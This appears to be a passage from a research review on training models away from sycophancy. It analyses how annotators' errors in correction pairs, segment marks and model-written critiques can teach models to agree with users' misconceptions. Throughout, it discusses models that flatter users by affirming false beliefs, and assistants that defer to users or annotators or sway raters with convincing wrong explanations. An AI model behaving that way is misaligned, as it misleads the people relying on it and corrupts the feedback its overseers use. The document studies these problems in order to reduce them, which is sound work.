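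Agreement between annotators is also weak evidence of accuracy if they make the same mistakes. In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, two evaluators' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with each other, but a single evaluator's verdict correlated at only 0.49 with whether the program worked. If their mistakes had been independent, their verdicts would have correlated at about $0.49^2$, or 0.24. The evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, so a faulty program that passed those tests fooled both of them. Similarly, two annotators who both believe the lightning myth will agree that the sentence needs no mark.

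### From detection rates to training pairs

This example, with invented rates, shows how annotators' mistakes carry over to correction pairs. Suppose a model agrees with a familiar myth in 40 of 100 responses. Annotators correct 60% of these, producing 24 pairs in which the preferred version is true. They also wrongly "correct" 5% of the 60 truthful responses, producing three pairs in which the preferred version repeats the myth. So 24 of the 27 pairs teach the model to correct the user.

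On a harder misconception, annotators might correct only 20% of the 40 agreeing responses and wrongly change 30% of the 60 truthful ones. The truth would then be the preferred option in eight pairs and the error in 18, so training would teach the model to agree with the misconception. A reward model fitted to these pairs would score agreement about 0.8 higher than the truth on average.

| Case | Responses that agree | False agreement corrected | Truthful responses wrongly changed | Pairs for the truth / for the error, per 100 responses |
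|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar myth | 40% | 60% | 5% | 24 / 3 |
| Hard misconception | 40% | 20% | 30% | 8 / 18 |
| Familiar myth, better model | 5% | 60% | 5% | 3 / 4.75 |

In the last row, the annotators are as good as in the first, but most of their pairs now teach the wrong lesson. The model agrees with the myth so rarely that wrong changes to its many truthful responses outnumber the real corrections. Write $a$ for the share of responses that agree with the false claim, $d$ for the share of those that annotators correct, and $f$ for the share of truthful responses that they wrongly change. Most pairs favour the truth only if

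$$a\,d>(1-a)\,f$$

This is a practical problem with current models. GPT-5.6 Terra, for instance, initially failed to take the correct position on only 2% of Tang and colleagues' questions. With $a$ at 2% and $d$ at 60%, annotators would have to leave almost 99% of the truthful responses alone for most of the pairs to be right. Longer conversations contain more errors to correct, but annotators would also read the arguments that led the model to make them, and these might persuade some annotators too.

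Choices between two responses don't have this weakness. If the model agrees 40% of the time, two independent responses to the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time. Annotators who choose the truthful one 80% of the time would then make about 38 right choices and 10 wrong ones per 100 pairs, which is more than with corrections, but with a larger share of them wrong. If the model agrees only 5% of the time, fewer than 10 pairs in 100 will disagree, but annotators will still choose correctly on 80% of those. Whether a developer should prefer corrections therefore depends on how sycophantic the model is and how good the annotators are.

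Wrong pairs can do harm even when they are a minority. Wenbin Wu corrupted increasing shares of the labels used to train reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters. The reward signal halved when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong. In the illustration, one in nine pairs is wrong for the familiar myth, below that range, and nine in 13 are wrong for the hard misconception, far above it. Accuracy on held-out pairs, the standard measure of a reward model's quality, hardly changed in Wu's experiments, so developers could easily miss the damage.

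An average over the whole dataset can also hide this problem. If four-fifths of the prompts contain familiar myths and one-fifth contain hard misconceptions, 78% of all correction pairs favour the truth. A developer who looked only at that figure would think the dataset was reasonably clean, although most pairs on the hard misconceptions train the model to agree with the user.

### What happens to a missed error

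For corrections, the illustration counts only the responses that annotators change. When they overlook the myth in 16 of the 40 agreeing responses, those 16 produce no pairs. The model learns less than it could have, but it doesn't learn anything false from them.

The same oversight does more damage in a segment reward model like the one Wu and colleagues trained, because the 16 overlooked sentences would count as correct. Of the 40 sentences that state the myth, 60% would be labeled "error" and 40% "no error".

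How much this matters depends on how the reward model turns its estimate into a reward. A model that learned these rates would estimate a 60% chance of an error for the myth and 5% for the truthful sentence. If the reward depends only on which label is more likely, the myth correctly gets −1 and the truth +1. But if annotators notice the myth only 40% of the time, the more likely label is "no error", and the myth gets the same +1 as the truth. A graded reward based on the estimated chance of an error would still be lower for the myth.

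Unmarked sentences are also useful, because they record how often annotators left truthful text alone. With a graded reward, the reward model scores the truth above the myth whenever annotators mark the myth more often than they mark the truthful sentence ($d>f$), regardless of the share of responses that agree. For the better model in the table, annotators still mark 60% of the false sentences and only 5% of the true ones, so a segment reward model could learn to score the truth higher from feedback that would push DPO towards the myth. Both methods fail on the hard misconception.

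A developer using DPO could try to recover this information by fine-tuning on the responses that annotators left unchanged. The first row of the table has 73 of these, but 16 contain the overlooked myth. Developers would do better to ask annotators to mark claims as "checked and correct" or "not checked", so that an oversight doesn't look like approval.

### The cue from a second response

An annotator who has never thought about lightning may read "You're right, lightning never strikes the same place twice" without suspicion, because the user and the model agree and nothing in the text suggests that the claim is in doubt. If a second response says that lightning often hits the same tall building several times a year, the annotator knows that one of the two must be wrong and can compare their reasons, even if he can't check them.

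The workers in Sharma and colleagues' study always compared a sycophantic response with a truthful one, so the results probably overstate how often people would notice the same misconception in a single response. On the passage questions in Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators had only part of this comparison. They saw both possible answers but an argument for only one, and they accepted a large share of the wrong answers. The two studies' tasks differ in too many other ways to show how much seeing a truthful response helps. A direct test would ask one group to correct a single sycophantic response and another group to correct the same response with a truthful one beside it.

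Annotators who mark or correct segments often see only one response. Wu and colleagues collected marks on one output per question, although their workers could compare it with the passages and the human-written answer. CH-Wang and colleagues showed two responses from the same model. The second response gives annotators a cue that something is wrong only if it contradicts the first, and the more sycophantic the model is, the less likely it is to contradict a sycophantic response. If the model agrees with a myth 40% of the time, a second response will contradict an agreeing one 60% of the time. If it agrees 90% of the time, the second response will usually repeat the myth, and an annotator may take the repetition as confirmation.

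A second response can also mislead annotators who read a polished argument for the myth and then wrongly change a correct sentence they would otherwise have left alone. Showing two responses could therefore raise both the share of errors that annotators catch and the share of truthful sentences that they wrongly change. For a model that is rarely sycophantic, even a small rise in wrong changes could outweigh the additional errors caught.

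## Help for annotators from planted claims, sources, experts and models

A second response that contradicts the first can alert annotators to an error, but they still may not know which response is right. Developers can help further by writing the false claim into the prompt themselves, supplying sources, hiring people who know the subject, or having a model suggest possible faults.

### Planted claims

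If a developer deliberately writes the lightning myth into a prompt, no annotator has to discover that it is false. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, used this idea to avoid annotators altogether. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, into claims like "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment" or its opposite. A fictional professor then agreed or disagreed with each claim at random. The right answer depended only on the claim, so following the professor didn't help a model during training.

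Before training, they tested each model on 100,000 of these claims without the professor's opinion and removed the ones it got wrong. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, it can't learn from that example that the right answer depends on the facts, and it might learn to guess instead.

The main test used 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. The models were versions of Google's Flan-PaLM with 8 to 540 billion parameters. Nearly all of them rejected these sums when asked neutrally but tended to accept them if the user did, which is sycophancy in the narrow sense. After training, every model except the smallest rejected almost all of the sums whatever the user said. The smallest agreed with every false sum. One of the 62-billion-parameter models also behaved erratically when Wei and colleagues skipped the filtering. On opinion questions with no right answer, the trained models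 repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often.

False sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 are obvious without an annotator, but the lightning myth is much harder to spot. Wei and colleagues left true sums out of the test because the models couldn't reliably recognise them even without a user's opinion. A model that had learned to disagree with everything would therefore have passed, although the mixture of true and false claims in training makes it less likely that the models learned to do this. All the training prompts followed one template, and sycophancy fell most on tests that resembled it. The models only had to choose "agree" or "disagree", so the results don't show how they would write a paragraph of advice.

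The 2026 trivia experiment with DPO, which cut Mistral-7B's sycophancy rate from 28% to 2%, also relied on planted claims and required the model to state the correct answer. Training with known answers can still have side effects. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) responded to models' correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-2-13B Chat switched to a wrong answer on 81% of questions. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this but weakened the models' arithmetic and coding. Training only the most influential attention heads (small components that pass information between tokens), roughly 4% of the total, worked about as well, with little loss of other abilities.

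When the developer knows the truth in advance, an answer key can decide which of two responses is better, so segment labels are no longer needed to correct annotators' bias. But the key doesn't show which sentences depend on the myth that lightning never strikes twice. Someone still has to notice that the advice about the oak must change and the warning about open water can stay. Marking sentences this way matters little for a one-line trivia answer and more for a long one. Knowing the truth also makes the marking easier, since the annotator only has to look for sentences that conflict with "lightning can strike twice".

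A developer can also know where the error is by planting it in the response. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The original and altered code form a minimal-edit pair, and the contractor knows where the bug is. An editor could similarly take sound advice about lightning and add the agreement and the oak, as GPT-4.1 did for some of the therapy responses in the experiment by Lai and colleagues. But people may not plant the kinds of errors that models make. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were, on average, more severe and harder to catch than those reviewers had found in ordinary output.

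Developers can also use planted claims to test the annotators. By adding to the ordinary work some responses with known errors and others known to be sound, they can estimate how often each annotator catches false agreement and how often each changes truthful text. These estimates would indicate, before any training, whether the resulting pairs are likely to favour the truth.

All of this covers only the falsehoods that somebody planted. Users' real prompts contain others, and an annotator still has to find out what is true in those cases.

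### Sources

All the workers in the fine-grained reward experiment by Wu and colleagues had Wikipedia passages to check against, so the experiment doesn't show how much the passages helped. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured this on single claims. They used 200 claims, half of them false, that other people had written to fool readers. Each crowd-worker judged 20 claims under one condition. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some saw the claim with a short explanation by ChatGPT, which had read the same paragraphs and gave a verdict. The last two columns split the claims by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

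| What workers saw | Correct, all claims | Correct, ChatGPT right | Correct, ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The passages raised accuracy by 14 percentage points. Reading them took about two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation. They also contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. If a search on lightning returned only pages about shelter, or a page that repeated the myth, reading the results would not help.

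Suppose annotators always act on their verdict about the user's claim and are equally accurate about true and false claims. Then most correction pairs favour the truth only if the model agrees with false claims more often than annotators misjudge them. At the accuracies Si and colleagues measured, giving annotators passages to read would lower that threshold from 41% to 27%. The claims in that study were unusually tricky, but even 27% is far above the first-reply failure rates Tang and colleagues found in current models.

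A more recent study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to segment marking because its raters judged single sentences. Crowd-workers, who could search the web, rated the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users and were right 75.1% of the time. An automatic checker that searched the web and compared each claim with what it found was right 87.7% of the time.

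The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences about which the checker was least confident. Workers without help judged 69.3% of these correctly. Showing workers the checker's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, raised this to 73.3%. The gain is smaller than in the study by Si and colleagues, perhaps partly because even the unaided workers could search the web.

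The benefit of the quotations also disappeared as the workers gained practice. In a later round, unaided workers from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult ones. Some of the improvement may be due to which workers chose to return, but a developer should check whether help that worked in a pilot still works months later.

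Neither study tested sycophancy. A worker who reads a claim on its own doesn't see a user and a model agreeing about it, and seeing them agree may make people less inclined to open the source.

### Experts

An expert can recognise errors that a crowd-worker would have to look up, and may notice more of their consequences. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how good crowd-workers' marks are. Workers who had passed a qualification task marked errors in short texts about weather, phones and football matches, with the underlying data in front of them. This cost about 50 cents per text. The researchers themselves then reviewed 108 of the marks.

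The reviewers judged 49 marks (45%) fully correct. Another 17 had the wrong category and four were partly correct, so about 65% of the marks seem to have identified a real problem. Thirty-one were wrong, and the reviewers couldn't decide on seven. For a correction pair, the category matters less than the location, so 65% is the more relevant figure. But the check covered only the marks that workers made, so it doesn't show how many errors they missed or whether experts marking the same texts from scratch would have done better.

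Experts don't always mark the same words either. For a dataset of propaganda techniques in news articles, Kasner and colleagues cite an agreement of 0.31 between expert annotators before they resolved their differences, where 1 means identical marks. That task has 18 overlapping categories, many of which require judgement, so experts would probably agree more on whether a sentence affirms the lightning myth.

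Generally competent annotators may also lack knowledge of the subject. A physician, for example, might do no better than a crowd-worker at checking a claim about lightning. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per item, but they still missed many of the inserted bugs, in part because they didn't know the software libraries used.

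For sycophancy, developers can save expert time by having experts assess claims instead of responses. A meteorologist can write down once that lightning can strike the same place twice and that a tree is never safe shelter. Less expensive annotators can then use that note to mark every response to the myth. Lai and colleagues instead had their expert remove unsuitable pairs after a model had written them, which requires the expert to read every pair.

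### Critiques written by models

A model can also read the response first and point out possible faults. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writer had planted to mislead readers. Annotators listed the faults they found in a summary, either alone or with eight model-written critiques that they could adopt, edit or ignore.

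| Misleading summaries | Without help | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of annotators' critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (calculated) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Annotators wrote more critiques with help, and the share that were valid hardly changed, so the number of invalid critiques per summary rose by about 70%. In a set of mostly truthful responses, the extra invalid critiques could matter more than the extra valid ones. Every one of these summaries had a planted flaw, so the help was tested where it is most useful.

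McAleese and colleagues repeated the idea with code and a stronger model. Their CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, attaches each comment to a quoted passage of the answer, so its output is already a set of segment marks with reasons. It caught more inserted bugs than the contractors did, but also reported more trivial or non-existent problems. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many real problems as CriticGPT alone, with a false-alarm rate between those of CriticGPT and unaided contractors. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between catches and false alarms would train the best model.

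They also had the critic examine ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic raised a problem, a contractor who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor did so in only 6%. Ordinary annotators had apparently missed many faults in real training data. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only responses the critic objected to, and some contractors may have accepted false objections.

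### Marking without people

If a model's marks are good enough, the developer can leave people out. Kasner and colleagues gave six language models of 2024 and early 2025 the same guidelines as human annotators. The researchers judged 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct, and 56.4% of the marks from models that reason before they answer. They judged 45% of crowd-workers' marks fully correct, but checked these on only one of the two tasks, so the models weren't necessarily better. The models were much cheaper, with OpenAI's o3-mini costing $3.60 per 1,000 texts, less than a hundredth of the price of crowd-workers.

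Models and people often marked different text. Even the model marks that the researchers accepted as correct covered only about half of the text that people marked, and a quarter if the category also had to match. Some model marks labeled rounded numbers as misleading, and a few were on sentences that the model's own explanation called accurate. Detailed guidelines helped, so written rules on dependent advice and reported beliefs would probably be worth giving to a model too. Kasner and colleagues add that marking spans is a poor way to record omissions. The same problem arises when a response is silent about the user's claim.

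Newer models have not removed the disagreement over boundaries. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compares several of them with human annotators who marked translation errors, using the F1 score, which is 1 when two sets of marks coincide and 0 when they share nothing. Two people reached at most 0.51, and the models mostly agreed with people even less. But at recognising error-free segments, one model, Qwen3.5-397B, matched the human annotators better than the annotators matched each other. This is encouraging for work on reducing sycophancy, because wrong changes to truthful text do the most damage when a model is rarely sycophantic.

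### When the assistant shares the misconception

A model that has learned the lightning myth as fact will miss the error in the first sentence of the oak response, and may describe the sentence to the annotator as correct. Si and colleagues found that when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, workers who read its explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for workers with no help. Many of those who read the explanation said they had trusted it because it sounded convincing or because they knew nothing about the topic.

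More annotators would make this worse. If five workers read the same wrong explanation and each had a 35% chance of resisting it, their majority would be right only 24% of the time, compared with 48% without the explanation. The labels would also look more reliable, since the workers would agree more often. McAleese and colleagues warn of this danger, saying that critics may remove some human biases but add consistent new ones.

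Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared kinds of help. Workers who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict were most accurate when the checker was right (84% to 86%), but less accurate than workers without help when it was wrong. Among practised workers, showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered accuracy overall. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a rater who gets a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater.

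Sending people only the doubtful cases doesn't solve the problem. Jain and colleagues ran their checker up to 50 times per sentence and passed a sentence to people only if agreement among its verdicts was 62% or less. With the evidence shown, this combination judged 91.3% of sentences correctly, better than the checker or people alone. But the checker's accuracy figures imply that about 125 of its 236 mistakes were on sentences above that threshold, which no person would have seen. A widely shared myth is likely to be among these mistakes, because a model trained on many copies of the myth may repeat it in every run.

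The assistant can also defer to the user or the annotator even when it has the correct information. If it reads the whole conversation, it may go along with the user's belief, as the model in training did. If the annotator can argue with it, it may give way to the annotator. The assistant doesn't need to see the user's belief or the annotator's arguments to check a fact. A developer could first give it only the claim, such as "lightning never strikes the same place twice", without indicating who believes it, and then have it compare the response with its verdict. The annotator could record a judgement before seeing the assistant's, and see quotations from sources instead of an argument.

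Neutral wording keeps the assistant from deferring to the user or annotator, but the assistant may still not know whether a claim is true. To address that, the developer needs claims whose truth someone has established independently. Planted claims would also let the developer test the assistant for sycophancy by presenting each one alone, then with a user who believes it, then with an annotator who leans towards it. If the verdict changes between versions, the assistant is sycophantic, and its marks will bring sycophancy into the feedback that is supposed to remove it.
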